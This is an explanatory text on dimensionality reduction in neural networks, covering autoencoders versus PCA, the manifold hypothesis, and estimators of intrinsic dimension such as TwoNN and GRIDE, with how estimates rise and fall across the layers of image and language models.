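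An autoencoder with nonlinear layers can do better than PCA. *Reducing the Dimensionality of Data with Neural Networks* (Hinton and Salakhutdinov, 2006) demonstrated this on several kinds of data. One dataset contained artificial images of curves, each 28 by 28 pixels. Three points in a plane determined each curve, so six numbers fixed all 784 pixels. The table gives the average squared error per test image. Errors are comparable only within a row.

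| Images | Neurons per layer, from input to code | Autoencoder's error | Error of PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves | 784, 400, 200, 100, 50, 25, 6 | 1.44 | 5.90 with 18 components |
| Handwritten digits | 784, 1000, 500, 250, 30 | 3.00 | 13.87 with 30 components |
| Patches of faces | 625, 2000, 1000, 500, 30 | 126 | 135 with 30 components |

On the curves, PCA had a larger error even when its code had three times as many numbers. PCA does worse partly because its outputs can fall outside the range of possible pixel values, so Hinton and Salakhutdinov also tried a version with a sigmoid at the output, which keeps them in range. Its error on the digits was 8.01, which closes slightly more than half of the gap between PCA and the autoencoder. This version connects the code directly to the input and the output, so the rest of the gap is due to the autoencoder's extra layers. The improvement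 on faces looks small, but Hinton and Salakhutdinov point out that squared pixel error does not fully reflect how well the autoencoder reproduced fine details that people notice.

They also trained an autoencoder to compress the frequencies of 2,000 word stems in each news story into a code of ten numbers. Stories with similar codes were more likely to share a topic than stories matched by a method based on PCA. The autoencoder was not given the topics, so learning to reconstruct the word frequencies was enough to give related stories similar codes.

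Hinton and Salakhutdinov first trained each layer of their deep networks separately to model the activations of the layer below, then trained the whole network with back-propagation. Without the first stage, the deep network for the curves produced the average training image for every input, although a shallower network could learn without it.

### Curved data and the manifold hypothesis

Six numbers can describe the curves better than 18 principal components because the images do not lie near a flat subspace. As a stroke moves steadily across an image, a pixel in its path lights up and then goes dark. Weighted sums of a fixed set of pictures can reproduce that sequence for every pixel only if the set is large. The images follow a bent path through the space of pixel values, and the stroke's position alone determines where on the path an image lies.

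The manifold hypothesis generalises this idea by proposing that many kinds of high-dimensional data lie on or near a manifold with far fewer dimensions. A manifold is a smooth, possibly curved set of points, such as a line, a circle or the surface of a ball. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2013) gives the example of images of a single three-dimensional object, which vary only with the lighting and the camera position. PCA fits a flat subspace to the data, so it works badly when the manifold is curved.

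Even one ReLU neuron can help an encoder to follow a curve. Take points on a circle of radius 1, starting at the bottom and going anticlockwise through the right-hand side and the top until halfway down to the left-hand side. The arc covers 225 degrees. One number, the distance travelled, describes each point, but no weighted sum of the coordinates x and y can do this job on an arc longer than a half-circle, because it always gives some pairs of points the same value. The height y, for instance, is 0.71 both at (0.71, 0.71) and at (−0.71, 0.71). Now let the code be

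c = y + 2 ReLU(−x)

On the right-hand side, x is positive, so the ReLU outputs zero and the code equals y, which rises from −1 to 1. Beyond the top, x is negative and the second term grows faster than y falls. The two points that had the same height now have the codes 0.71 and 2.12, and c increases all along the arc. A larger network can combine many such bends and so use a different weighted sum on each stretch of the data. The decoder must also be nonlinear, since a linear one could only place its outputs on a straight line.

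Natural images probably have some structure of this kind. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, repeat two common arguments for it. Small changes in brightness or contrast connect each image to many similar ones, and randomly chosen pixel values almost never form a meaningful picture. They also estimated the number of dimensions from the distances between neighbouring images. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the estimates ranged from 26 to 43, compared with 150,528 pixel values per image. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they ranged from 7 to 13.

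To check the method, Pope and colleagues used an image generator that turns 128 numbers into a picture, and fixed all but ten of those numbers. The method estimated close to ten dimensions for the generator's pictures of one dog breed. In another test, networks needed more examples to tell two dog breeds apart when more of the generator's numbers could vary, but changing the size of the pictures made little difference. So the number of pixels is a poor predictor of how hard such a dataset is to learn.

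The exact numbers are much less certain. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) used a different method, based on a network that generates images by removing noise, and estimated about 97 dimensions for MNIST. That is far below the 784 pixels in each image, but at least seven times the estimates of Pope and colleagues. Shrinking the digits to 12 by 12 pixels lowered the estimate to about 30. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that one cannot be sure a dataset resembles a sample from a manifold or meets their method's assumptions. A direct test of the manifold hypothesis exists in theory, but the review *Manifold learning* (2023) describes it as impractical because it requires quantities that are usually unknown, including the manifold's dimension and volume.

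It may also be wrong to model the data as a single smooth manifold. Variables that are independent of one another fill all the available dimensions. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) points out that this is a problem for whole images, because pixels far apart may be nearly independent. The evidence is better for small patches. The same paper cites earlier work that found that three-by-three-pixel patches concentrate around a two-dimensional manifold. *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) notes that data can also consist of separate pieces with different dimensions.

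Token embeddings, the vectors a language model starts with, seem to fit the manifold hypothesis less well. *Advancing mathematics research with generative AI* (2025) describes work that found no smooth low-dimensional manifold matching their local statistical structure. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) accepts similar findings and assumes only that a manifold approximates the vectors within each small neighbourhood of related meanings. This weaker hypothesis is enough for many uses, because a network can represent these separate neighbourhoods if it can use different features for different ones.

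### What counts as irrelevant depends on the task

An autoencoder has to rebuild its input, while a classifier only has to get the label right, and these goals can require opposite features.

Suppose a network has to determine which end of the greenhouse is warmer from the same two readings as before. The label is the sign of x1 − x2. PCA with one component keeps x1 + x2, which has 95 percent of the variance. Swapping the two readings reverses the label but leaves this sum unchanged, so if each pair of readings is as common as its swapped version, the sum doesn't help predict the label. A single neuron with weights 1 and −1 solves the task by computing the difference that PCA discards, which has only 5 percent of the variance. Training on the labels should lead to weights close to a multiple of (1, −1).

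A network can also have both goals at once. Suppose that a linear network with one code neuron has to predict the size of the difference, x1 − x2, and also reconstruct the readings, with reconstruction errors counting λ times as much as prediction errors. If the neuron encodes the sum, the prediction error is 0.2 (the variance of the difference) and the reconstruction error is 0.1. If it encodes the difference, the prediction error is zero and the reconstruction error is 1.9. The total errors are therefore

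- 0.2 + 0.1λ for the sum
- 1.9λ for the difference

The two features do equally well at λ = 1/9, and no mixture of them does better than both. The difference is the best feature when λ is below 1/9, and the sum is best when λ is above it. The sum has so much more variance than the difference that it is still the best feature when reconstruction counts for only a fifth as much as prediction.

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, analysed this combined objective for any number of variables and found a similar conflict in photographs. They reduced the images in TinyImagenet, a collection of small photographs, to the principal directions with the most variance, which held 90 percent of the total variance. An image network trained on these versions reached 45 percent accuracy. The same kind of network reached 55 percent when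 they kept only directions with little variance, which held 20 percent of the total. (The two shares of variance add up to more than 100 percent because the sets of directions overlap.) This is probably because large areas of brightness and colour hold most of the variance in a photograph, while the edges and textures that identify an object hold little.

The strength of the conflict between reconstruction and classification depends on the images and categories. For images without a background, Balestriero and LeCun calculated that the two tasks need largely the same directions, even with a code a fifth the size of the input. The conflict grew with finer categories and more realistic images. They also found that autoencoders learn the high-variance directions first, and that networks with the same reconstruction error could differ greatly in classification accuracy, from 50 to almost 90 percent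 on a set of ten image classes. Hiding parts of the image and training the network to fill them in can reduce the conflict, though how much depends on the dataset and on the shape and size of the hidden parts.

So a low reconstruction error shows that a code has kept the relationships with the most variance, which are not necessarily the right ones.

For networks trained to predict a number, Xu and Yu (2024), in *Neural Networks Perform Sufficient Dimension Reduction*, make the alternative goal exact. Sufficient dimension reduction looks for the smallest set of weighted sums that gives the average response as accurately as all the inputs together. One of their examples has ten independent inputs, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the response

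y = (x1 − 2x2)³ + noise

All ten inputs have the same variance and are uncorrelated, so every direction has the same variance and PCA cannot rank them. But one direction, x1 − 2x2, contains all the information in the inputs that helps to predict y. Xu and Yu trained networks whose first layer could use at most q independent weighted sums of the inputs, for every q from 1 to 10. Each time, the first layer contained a direction very close to x1 − 2x2 and gave it the most weight, even when it could use all ten.

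Xu and Yu then proved that, under certain conditions, the first layer of the best-fitting network spans exactly the directions relevant to the task. These conditions include that the network is large enough and that its first layer uses only as many weighted sums as the task needs. Without the limit on weighted sums, the first layer still contains the relevant directions but can contain others too. The theorem applies to the best possible network, which training may not find, but their experiments suggest that training can get close. In a simulation with six inputs and three relevant directions, the network's error in locating those directions was 0.075 with 1,000 examples, compared with 0.554 for the best of five older statistical methods. On simpler problems, the older methods did about as well.

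### Fewer neurons, fewer coordinates or fewer directions that matter

"Dimensionality reduction" can mean that a layer has fewer neurons than the input has numbers, that its representation needs fewer independent coordinates, or that fewer directions in it affect the output. These are different claims, and one can be true while the others are false. Suppose a network for the greenhouse has three hidden neurons without nonlinearities:

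h1 = x1 + x2

h2 = x1 − x2

h3 = x1

If the output depends only on the sign of h2, the three claims give different answers:

| Claim | What one counts | Input | Hidden layer | True here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer neurons | Width | 2 | 3 | No, it rises |
| Fewer intrinsic dimensions | Independent coordinates | 2 | 2 | No, it stays the same |
| Fewer directions that affect the output | Directions in which a change can alter the answer | 2 | 1 | Yes |

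The hidden layer has only two independent coordinates because h3 is always the average of h1 and h2. Only one direction affects the output because the last step uses only h2. Two of the input numbers affect the output, but it depends on only one combination of them. The number of directions that affect the output has therefore fallen from two to one only in the sense that the hidden layer has isolated that combination in a single neuron.

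The claim about neurons often fails in real networks. *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019) lists the widths of several layers of VGG-16, a convolutional image network. An image enters as 150,528 numbers. The first pooling layer, which combines neighbouring positions into a coarser grid, outputs 802,816. The next four pooling layers output 401,408, 200,704, 100,352 and 25,088, and the last two hidden layers output 4,096 each. The representation stays wider than the input until the fourth pooling layer. Even the autoencoder for digits, which was designed to reduce dimensions, begins by widening 784 pixels to 1,000 neurons. The residual stream of a transformer, as described above, has the same width at every layer.

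A network's designer chooses the width of each layer, so width doesn't show what training has done. The number of coordinates that a representation needs is more informative. Ansuini and colleagues found that this number was much smaller than the width throughout the trained image networks they measured.

An early theoretical account shows why even a fall in dimension need not be a result of learning. Huang (2017), in *Mechanisms of dimensionality reduction and decorrelation in deep neural networks*, analysed networks with random weights and the same number of neurons, N, in every layer. He used a mean-field approximation, a method from physics that replaces the combined effect of many neurons on each other with its statistical average. His measure of dimension is

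D = (λ1 + ... + λN)² / (λ1² + ... + λN²)

where the λs are the eigenvalues of a layer's covariance matrix. If all N eigenvalues are equal, D is N. If one is much larger than the others, D is close to 1. For the two thermometers, it is 2²/(1.9² + 0.1²), or about 1.1.

Huang found that D falls from layer to layer, whatever the width. Neurons in the same layer receive the same inputs, and random weight vectors are almost never exactly at right angles, so the neurons' activations are slightly correlated even if the inputs are not. This correlation makes the eigenvalues less equal. With each layer, the variance concentrates in fewer directions. Because the weights are random, this happens without training data or a task.

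D can also fall without the network losing information. A square matrix of random weights almost always has an inverse, and tanh, the S-shaped nonlinearity in Huang's network, never gives two different sums the same value. In principle, one could therefore recover the input exactly from any layer. The number of independent coordinates stays the same while D falls. Huang calls D the intrinsic dimensionality, but it measures how evenly the variance is spread over straight directions.

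Huang also trained networks, one layer at a time and without labels, on artificial data. D again fell from layer to layer. During training, D rose and then fell to a stable value. He suggests that compact representations may remove irrelevant variation and make features easier to read out. That is plausible, but his calculation cannot test it because it includes no task that would make some of the variation irrelevant.

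Of the three claims, only the one about directions that affect the output refers to a task. For the last hidden layer, part of this claim follows from the network's design. The version of VGG-16 that Ansuini and colleagues trained to recognise 40 objects computes each of its 40 scores as a weighted sum of 4,096 activations. At most 40 independent directions can influence those scores, so at least 4,056 have no effect on them, even before training. Training determines which directions affect the scores and what the earlier layers encode along them.

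The number of directions that matter is harder to define for earlier layers. A change in some direction may not affect the network's answer for one image, because it reaches only ReLU neurons that output zero, but may change the answer for another image in which those neurons are active. Only a few directions may therefore matter for each image, even if many matter across the whole dataset.

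## How do researchers measure the dimension of a representation?

The designer of a network chooses each layer's width, but researchers have to estimate how many dimensions the layer's representation needs. They run a sample of inputs through the network, record the layer's activation vectors and treat each vector as a point. Some methods count the straight directions along which the points spread. Others estimate the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe the points locally.

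### Counting straight directions

Linear measures start from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. One common measure is the smallest number of principal components that together account for at least 90 percent of the variance. The two thermometers had eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1, so one component accounts for 95 percent and the count is 1. The threshold is arbitrary, though, and at 96 percent the count would be 2.

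The participation ratio, which Huang called D, needs no threshold. It is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. It is about 1.1 for the thermometers, and it is exactly 10 when ten eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out that adding a tiny eleventh eigenvalue would barely change the participation ratio but would raise the number of nonzero eigenvalues to 11.

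The participation ratio depends heavily on the size of the sample. Chun and colleagues show that with P inputs and Q recorded neurons, the measured value is approximately given by

1/measured = 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true

If the true value is 200 and there are 1,000 inputs and 500 neurons, the right side is 0.001 + 0.002 + 0.005 = 0.008, so the measured value is only 125. The approximation assumes large numbers and activation vectors of similar length. The bias arises because the usual calculation averages over pairs of inputs and pairs of neurons, including pairs that contain the same input or neuron twice. Chun and colleagues correct it by leaving those pairs out.

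Noise has the opposite effect. Suppose a layer of 100 neurons has two eigenvalues of 10 and 98 of zero, so the ratio is 2. Noise with a variance of 0.1 in every direction adds 0.1 to each eigenvalue, and the ratio becomes 30²/205, or about 4.4. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes this problem in a comparison of language models, where the noise came from differences in a token's representation between contexts. The variance of this noise differed between models by a factor of 700, so one correction would not have suited them all.

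Rescaling neurons can also change the participation ratio without changing what the network computes. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) examines this kind of problem. For example, two uncorrelated ReLU neurons whose activations both have variance 1 have a participation ratio of 2. Multiplying one neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output the same for every input, but it raises that neuron's variance to 100 and lowers the participation ratio to 1.02.

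### One coordinate in two directions

Even when computed exactly, a linear measure can be far from the intrinsic dimension. For points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, the coordinates cos θ and sin θ each have variance ½ and are uncorrelated, so both eigenvalues are ½ and the participation ratio is 2. The 90 percent rule also gives 2. But the angle θ alone determines each point's position, so the intrinsic dimension is 1.

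The difference can be much larger. If we add the coordinates cos 2θ and sin 2θ, and so on up to cos 50θ and sin 50θ, all 100 coordinates have variance ½ and are uncorrelated. The participation ratio is therefore 100, although the points still lie on a single closed curve. Ansuini and colleagues also found a large difference in the last hidden layer of VGG-16, where about 200 components were needed to capture 90 percent of the variance, but the estimated intrinsic dimension was about 18.

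### TwoNN

The estimate of 18 came from TwoNN, short for "two nearest neighbours". *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method, which uses the fact that the volume of a ball grows with its radius at a rate that depends on the dimension. Doubling the radius doubles the length of a line segment, multiplies the area of a disc by 4, and multiplies the volume of a three-dimensional ball by 8.

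For each point, one finds the distance r1 to its nearest neighbour and the distance r2 to its second nearest, and takes the ratio μ = r2/r1. Suppose the points have roughly constant density this close to the chosen point. The only other point within distance r2 is the nearest neighbour, and it is equally likely to be anywhere in that ball. The ratio is larger than μ if the nearest neighbour lies within r2/μ of the centre. In d dimensions, a ball of this smaller radius has a fraction μ^−d of the volume, so

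P(ratio > μ) = μ^−d

The density of the points has dropped out. Differentiating gives the probability density of the ratio:

f(μ) = d × μ^−(d+1), for μ ≥ 1

The estimate of d is the value that makes the observed ratios most probable. If the N ratios are independent, the logarithm of their joint probability density is

N ln d − (d + 1) × sum(ln μ)

Its derivative with respect to d is N/d − sum(ln μ). Setting this to zero gives

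d = N / sum(ln μ)

Here is the calculation for five points with made-up distances:

| Point | r1 | r2 | μ | ln μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.10 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 0.223 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 0.405 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.90 | 0.642 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.00 | 1.099 |

The logarithms add up to 2.46, so the estimate is 5/2.46, or about 2.0. Five points are far too few in practice. The last point's large ratio contributes almost half of the sum, and without that point the estimate would be 2.9.

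Facco and colleagues guard against this by discarding the largest tenth of the ratios. They also fit a straight line to the distribution of the ratios instead of using the formula above. In a test with 2,500 points on a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, they estimated a dimension of 2.01. For a 20-dimensional dataset with many outlying points, the estimate was 6.05 with all the ratios and 22.16 without the largest tenth. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) found TwoNN among the best of the methods that treat data as locally flat.

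TwoNN uses only the distances between data points, so a layer's width doesn't directly affect its estimate. Ansuini and colleagues placed artificial data of known dimension in a space of 100,000 dimensions and saw no significant loss of accuracy.

### GRIDE and the choice of scale

A point's two nearest neighbours may be so close that the distances between them are mostly noise. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022), in *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator*, therefore extended TwoNN to more distant neighbours. Their method, GRIDE, usually compares the distance to a point's 2k-th neighbour with the distance to its k-th. A ball with twice as many points should have about twice the volume, so for large k the ratio should be close to 2^(1/d). That is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a plane and 1.07 in ten dimensions. The exact density of the ratio is

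f(μ) = d(μ^d − 1)^(k−1) / (B(k,k) × μ^((2k−1)d+1))

where B(k,k) is a number that depends only on k. For k = 1 this is the TwoNN density. For larger k there is no simple formula for the estimate of d, but a computer can find the most probable value.

Denti and colleagues tested both methods on 5,000 points along a spiral, with noise added in all three dimensions. The spiral has an intrinsic dimension of 1.

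| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| TwoNN, all 5,000 points | 2.99 |
| TwoNN, a random 5 of the points | 1.71 |
| GRIDE, 100th and 200th neighbours | 2.70 |
| GRIDE, 250th and 500th neighbours | 1.56 |
| GRIDE, 750th and 1,500th neighbours | 1.00 |

Using fewer points also increases the distance between neighbours, which is why TwoNN's estimate comes closer to 1 with only five points. But with so few points, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.69 to 4.37. GRIDE can estimate dimension at large distances without discarding data.

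This test also shows that the scale is hard to choose. The GRIDE estimates are still falling when they reach 1.00, so someone who did not know the answer would have no reason to stop there. Denti and colleagues found that, on uniform data with up to ten dimensions, estimates fall towards 1 as the neighbourhoods grow to include most of the dataset. Researchers therefore look for a plateau, a range of scales over which the estimate hardly changes. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, plotted the estimate against k for each model, layer and text collection, and picked a plateau by eye. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) uses a similar procedure, with k from 1 to 4,096.

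### Noise, curvature and too few points

With noisy data, a larger sample can give a worse estimate. Facco and colleagues put 50,000 points on a plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. TwoNN gave the correct value of 2 for samples of about 1,000 points. In larger samples, the neighbours were closer together, so noise made up more of the distance between them and the estimate rose. For images of the handwritten digit 2, the estimate was stable at 13.4 in samples of 300 to 500 images, but higher for all 1,032.

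At larger scales, curvature becomes a problem. On a rolled-up sheet, a large neighbourhood can include points from the next turn of the roll, which are close in space but far apart along the sheet. The density of points is also less likely to be constant. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) describes the choice of scale as a trade-off between robustness to noise and the assumption of uniform density.

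High-dimensional data may have no suitable scale. Halving the distance between neighbours takes 4 times as many points on a plane, but about a million (2^20) times as many in 20 dimensions. *Intrinsic dimension estimation for locally undersampled data* (Erba, Gherardi and Rotondo, 2019) reports that no method available at the time was reliable when neighbourhoods contained too few points. The ratios μ also become harder to tell apart as the dimension d increases. The average of ln μ is 1/d, so the second neighbour is typically about 5 percent farther away than the first in 20 dimensions, and 1 percent farther in 100.

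For these reasons, TwoNN underestimates the true dimension when it is above about 20, and Ansuini and colleagues treat such estimates as lower bounds. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) reports that the error grows drastically with dimension in tests on manifolds of known dimension. Lower bounds are also a poor basis for comparing layers unless the error is consistent across layers.

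### Which words are in the sample?

For a language model, researchers also have to choose which tokens' vectors to use. Cheng and colleagues use the last token of each text, because in these models only the last token can receive information from the whole text. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) show in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* that the word at that position can strongly affect the result.

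Osman and colleagues applied GRIDE to Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, using 10,000 passages that ended in nouns and 10,000 that ended in prepositions. At almost every layer, the noun representations had the higher dimension. But the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When they used 25 words of each kind, with 400 passages per word and similar word frequencies, the preposition representations had the higher dimension.

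This reversal is possible because vectors for the same word in different contexts tend to form a cluster. If GRIDE uses fewer neighbours than there are passages per word, they can all come from the same word, and the estimate describes how that word's representation varies with context. If even the nearer of its two chosen neighbours has to come from another word, the estimate describes how the words differ from one another. With N passages in total and the farther neighbour at position k, the shift from the first case to the second begins when there are N/k different words. Osman and colleagues confirmed this formula in eight models without fitting any parameters.

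Here the farthest neighbour was the 128th, so the change begins at 10,000/128, or about 78 words. In the unmatched sample, each preposition had about 230 passages on average and each noun about four. GRIDE therefore largely measured variation within single words for prepositions and variation between different words for nouns. The matched samples compare only variation within a word, so they do not show that prepositions as a group have a richer representation than nouns.

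### Is there one true dimension?

An anonymous reviewer of the 2019 paper by Ansuini and colleagues asked how well defined intrinsic dimension is for real data. A real object can presumably change continuously in infinitely many ways and still belong to the same class. On this view, the "real" dimension is infinite, and noise and sample size determine the finite number measured. Facco and colleagues take a similar position on molecules. Given unlimited data, a flexible molecule has three dimensions per atom, but it can hardly move in most of these directions, and the useful dimension is the number of directions in which it can move a lot.

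Strictly speaking, a language model's representations have dimension zero. Schulte and Rügamer note that there are only countably many possible texts, so the representations form a countable set of points, and any such set has dimension zero.

Schulte and Rügamer's main criticism also applies to image networks. Nearly all standard layers can stretch the distance between two points only by a limited factor, though for attention this is true only if the inputs are bounded. Such a layer can bend a curve or flatten a surface, but it cannot turn a curve into a surface, so the true intrinsic dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next. Yet published estimates usually rise in the early layers. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates do not track the true dimension, even in relative terms.

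Schulte and Rügamer found a more direct explanation for the rise in three language models. In early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts, which lowers the ratio between them. For example, if two distances grow from 1 and 2 to 4 and 5, their ratio falls from 2 to 1.25, and the TwoNN estimate from that ratio alone rises from 1.4 to 4.5. Across layers, the estimates also rose and fell much like the entropy of the eigenvalues, which measures how evenly the variance is spread over straight directions. Schulte and Rügamer suggest interpreting the estimates as an indication of this evenness instead.

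The criticism is convincing if "dimension" means the strict dimension of a manifold, which depends on ever smaller neighbourhoods. But an estimate at a fixed scale can correctly rise even when the strict dimension stays the same. The noisy plane has 22 strict dimensions, though only two are visible at a coarse scale. If a layer multiplied the 20 faint directions by 1,000, the strict dimension would still be 22, while the estimate at that coarse scale would rise above 2.

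The similarity to entropy does not make linear measures a substitute for intrinsic dimension. The two estimates for VGG-16 were 200 and 18, and *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* cites a 2025 study that related intrinsic dimension to how language models combine meanings, and linear dimension to more superficial properties of the text. Estimators of intrinsic dimension also rest on different assumptions, so *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) warns against comparing their values directly.

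### Comparing two representations

Two layers can have the same dimension and encode entirely different things, so researchers also compare representations directly. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how similar the inputs are to one another in each layer. In its linear version, one subtracts the average activation vector and then takes the dot product of the vectors for every pair of inputs. This gives a table K for one layer and a table L for the other. The tables have the same size even if the layers have different widths, and their similarity is

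CKA = sum(K × L) / √(sum(K²) × sum(L²))

where each sum runs over all entries. The result lies between 0 and 1, and rotating a representation or enlarging it uniformly makes no difference.

In the rectangle formed by the four kinds of berry described earlier, a berry's dot product is 2 with itself, −2 with the berry at the opposite corner and 0 with the other two. In the tetrahedron, it is 3 with itself and −1 with each of the others. Multiplying the matching dot products and adding the results over all 16 ordered pairs gives 32. The sums of squares are 32 for the rectangle and 48 for the tetrahedron, so CKA is 32/√(32 × 48), or about 0.82. If the tetrahedron has only half the height (k = ½), CKA rises to 0.98. A flat boundary can still separate the berries by the product ab in this shorter tetrahedron, but not in the rectangle. Directions with little variance hardly affect CKA, even when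 they carry information that the other layer lacks.

Information imbalance asks whether neighbours in one representation, A, are also neighbours in another, B. For each of N points, one finds the nearest neighbour in A and looks up its rank in B, where rank 1 is the nearest point, rank 2 the second nearest, and so on. Then

Δ(A→B) = (2/N) × average rank in B

With 1,000 points, an average rank of 5 gives Δ = 0.01. If A contains no information about B, the average rank is about 500 and Δ is about 1.

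Unlike CKA, this measure depends on direction. Suppose A contains both coordinates of 1,000 random points in a square, and B contains only their horizontal coordinates. A point's nearest neighbour in the square ranks about 20th on average among its neighbours by horizontal position, so Δ(A→B) is about 0.04. But its nearest neighbour by horizontal position can be at any height, so Δ(B→A) is far larger. A therefore predicts B much better than B predicts A.

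Cheng and colleagues chose information imbalance as their main measure partly because of this asymmetry. They also tried three symmetric measures, but only linear CKA gave interpretable results, which broadly agreed with those from information imbalance. Information imbalance uses only the nearest neighbour in A, so noise at very short distances can distort it, as it can distort TwoNN.

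## Does dimension fall as features become more abstract?

Features can become more abstract while the estimated intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates a representation needs, rises. In most of the trained image networks that researchers have measured, the estimate rises through the early layers and falls only later. If each layer simply replaced details with something more general, the estimate should fall from the start. Large language models also go through a high-dimensional phase, and in the most detailed study of it, information about grammar and meaning became fully readable during that phase, before the dimension fell.

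### Rise and fall in image networks

Ansuini and colleagues first saw the pattern in a VGG-16 network they adapted to recognise 40 computer-generated objects, each shown in 36 views. The TwoNN estimate of dimension rose up to the first pooling layer and then fell at every later layer they measured. It was about 19 at the fourth pooling layer.

They then measured 14 networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet (an early deep image network), eight versions of VGG, and five ResNets, whose layers add their results to a running representation much as a transformer's layers do. Each estimate used about 500 images of one category, such as koalas or butterflies, and the researchers averaged the estimates over seven categories. In the VGG and ResNet models, the average dimension peaked at 100 to 120 between 20 and 40 percent of the way through the layers, then fell towards the output. The curves nearly coincided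 when plotted against relative depth, although these networks had between 11 and 152 layers. AlexNet's early rise was smaller. Because TwoNN underestimates dimensions above about 20, the true peaks may be higher.

An increase in the number of neurons cannot explain the rise. In VGG-16, the estimate kept rising after the width had begun to fall.

For the last hidden layer, Ansuini and colleagues used about 2,000 training images from all ImageNet categories. The estimates ranged from about 12 for the deepest ResNet to about 25 for AlexNet, in layers of 512 to 4,096 neurons. Networks with a lower dimension in this layer also made fewer errors on new images. The correlation between dimension and test error was 0.94 across all 14 networks and 0.99 among the five ResNets. (An error here means that the correct category was not among the network's five highest scores.)

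This correlation is across networks with different designs, and the better designs may have lowered both the dimension and the error. Ansuini and colleagues also trained one VGG-16 design 50 times on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. Among these networks, the correlation between dimension and accuracy was −0.003. The accuracies hardly differed, so this test could not have detected a weak relationship, but the result does not support the idea that, within one design, the network with the lowest final dimension will be the most accurate.

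Linear measures did not show most of the pattern. The number of principal components needed to explain 90 percent of the variance followed a similar curve in trained and untrained versions of VGG-16, whereas the TwoNN estimate changed substantially with training. Ansuini and colleagues also generated artificial data with the same covariances as VGG-16's last hidden layer but no other structure. The estimated dimension of the artificial data was about 100 times that of the real representation and kept growing with sample size. The low dimension of the real representation therefore depends on curved relationships among the neurons, which covariances cannot capture.

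### Why does the estimate rise first?

In a VGG-16 with random weights, the TwoNN estimate stayed low and nearly flat from input to output. Ansuini and colleagues attribute this to layers of random weights roughly preserving the distances between images, which keeps the estimate near its low value at the input. This suggests that the rise in the trained network results from learning.

They suspected that the input has a low estimated dimension because a few irrelevant properties, such as overall brightness, account for most of the differences between photographs. To test this, they used the handwritten digits of MNIST, on which a small convolutional network had shown no early rise in dimension. They added a random amount of brightness to each image, the same for all its pixels. The input's estimated dimension fell from about 13 to about 3. A network trained on the altered digits still reached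 about 98 percent accuracy, and its estimated dimension now rose in the first layers before it fell.

The added brightness lowered the estimate even though it gave the images one more independent way to vary. A smaller example shows how this can happen. Suppose 1,000 points each have a shape coordinate between 0 and 1 and a brightness coordinate between 0 and 10,000. Sorted by brightness, neighbouring points are about 10 apart. The largest possible difference in shape, 1, increases a distance of 10 only to √101, or about 10.05. The distances are almost the same as on a line, so TwoNN gives a dimension of about 1. If a layer divides the brightness by 10,000, the same points fill a square and the estimate rises to 2, although the layer added no coordinates.

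A neuron can also remove shared brightness completely if its weights add up to zero. For example, a neuron that computes the difference x1 − x2 between two neighbouring pixels gives the same result if both brighten by the same amount. Edge detectors make this kind of comparison, so the early layers can gain invariance, one of the three senses of abstraction described earlier, while their estimated dimension rises.

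The brightness test used a small network and an artificial disturbance, so it shows one possible mechanism but does not show that the same mechanism produces the much higher peaks in large networks. Its result is also consistent with Schulte and Rügamer's criticism that the estimate can rise when the strict dimension does not.

### What makes it fall?

The later fall in dimension could be a side effect of fitting the training data, or it could depend on a real relationship between the images and their labels. Ansuini and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the labels of the MNIST digits. The small network learned all the shuffled training labels without error, but they followed no rule that it could apply to new digits. Its estimated dimension fell with the correct labels, but with the shuffled labels it grew considerably in the second half of the network and almost reached the maximum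 possible in the ten-neuron output layer.

A likely reason is that correct labels let a network treat all sevens alike. With shuffled labels, two nearly identical sevens may need different answers, so the network has to preserve the small details that distinguish them. The fall in dimension therefore seems to depend on how the labels relate to the images, though this control, too, comes from one small network.

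As Ansuini and colleagues trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the estimated dimension rose in the early and middle layers and fell in the last ones. In the last hidden layer, though, it dropped quickly and then slowly rose again without much overfitting, so a rising dimension is not a reliable sign that a network has begun to memorise its training data.

In *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks*, Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues (2019) found a rise and fall in dimension using two other estimators, one based on short distances and the other on long ones. They measured each class separately in a convolutional network trained on pictures of clothing and in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The ReLU steps raised the dimension by a factor of about 1.16 on average, and most of the reduction came from the weighted sums before them.

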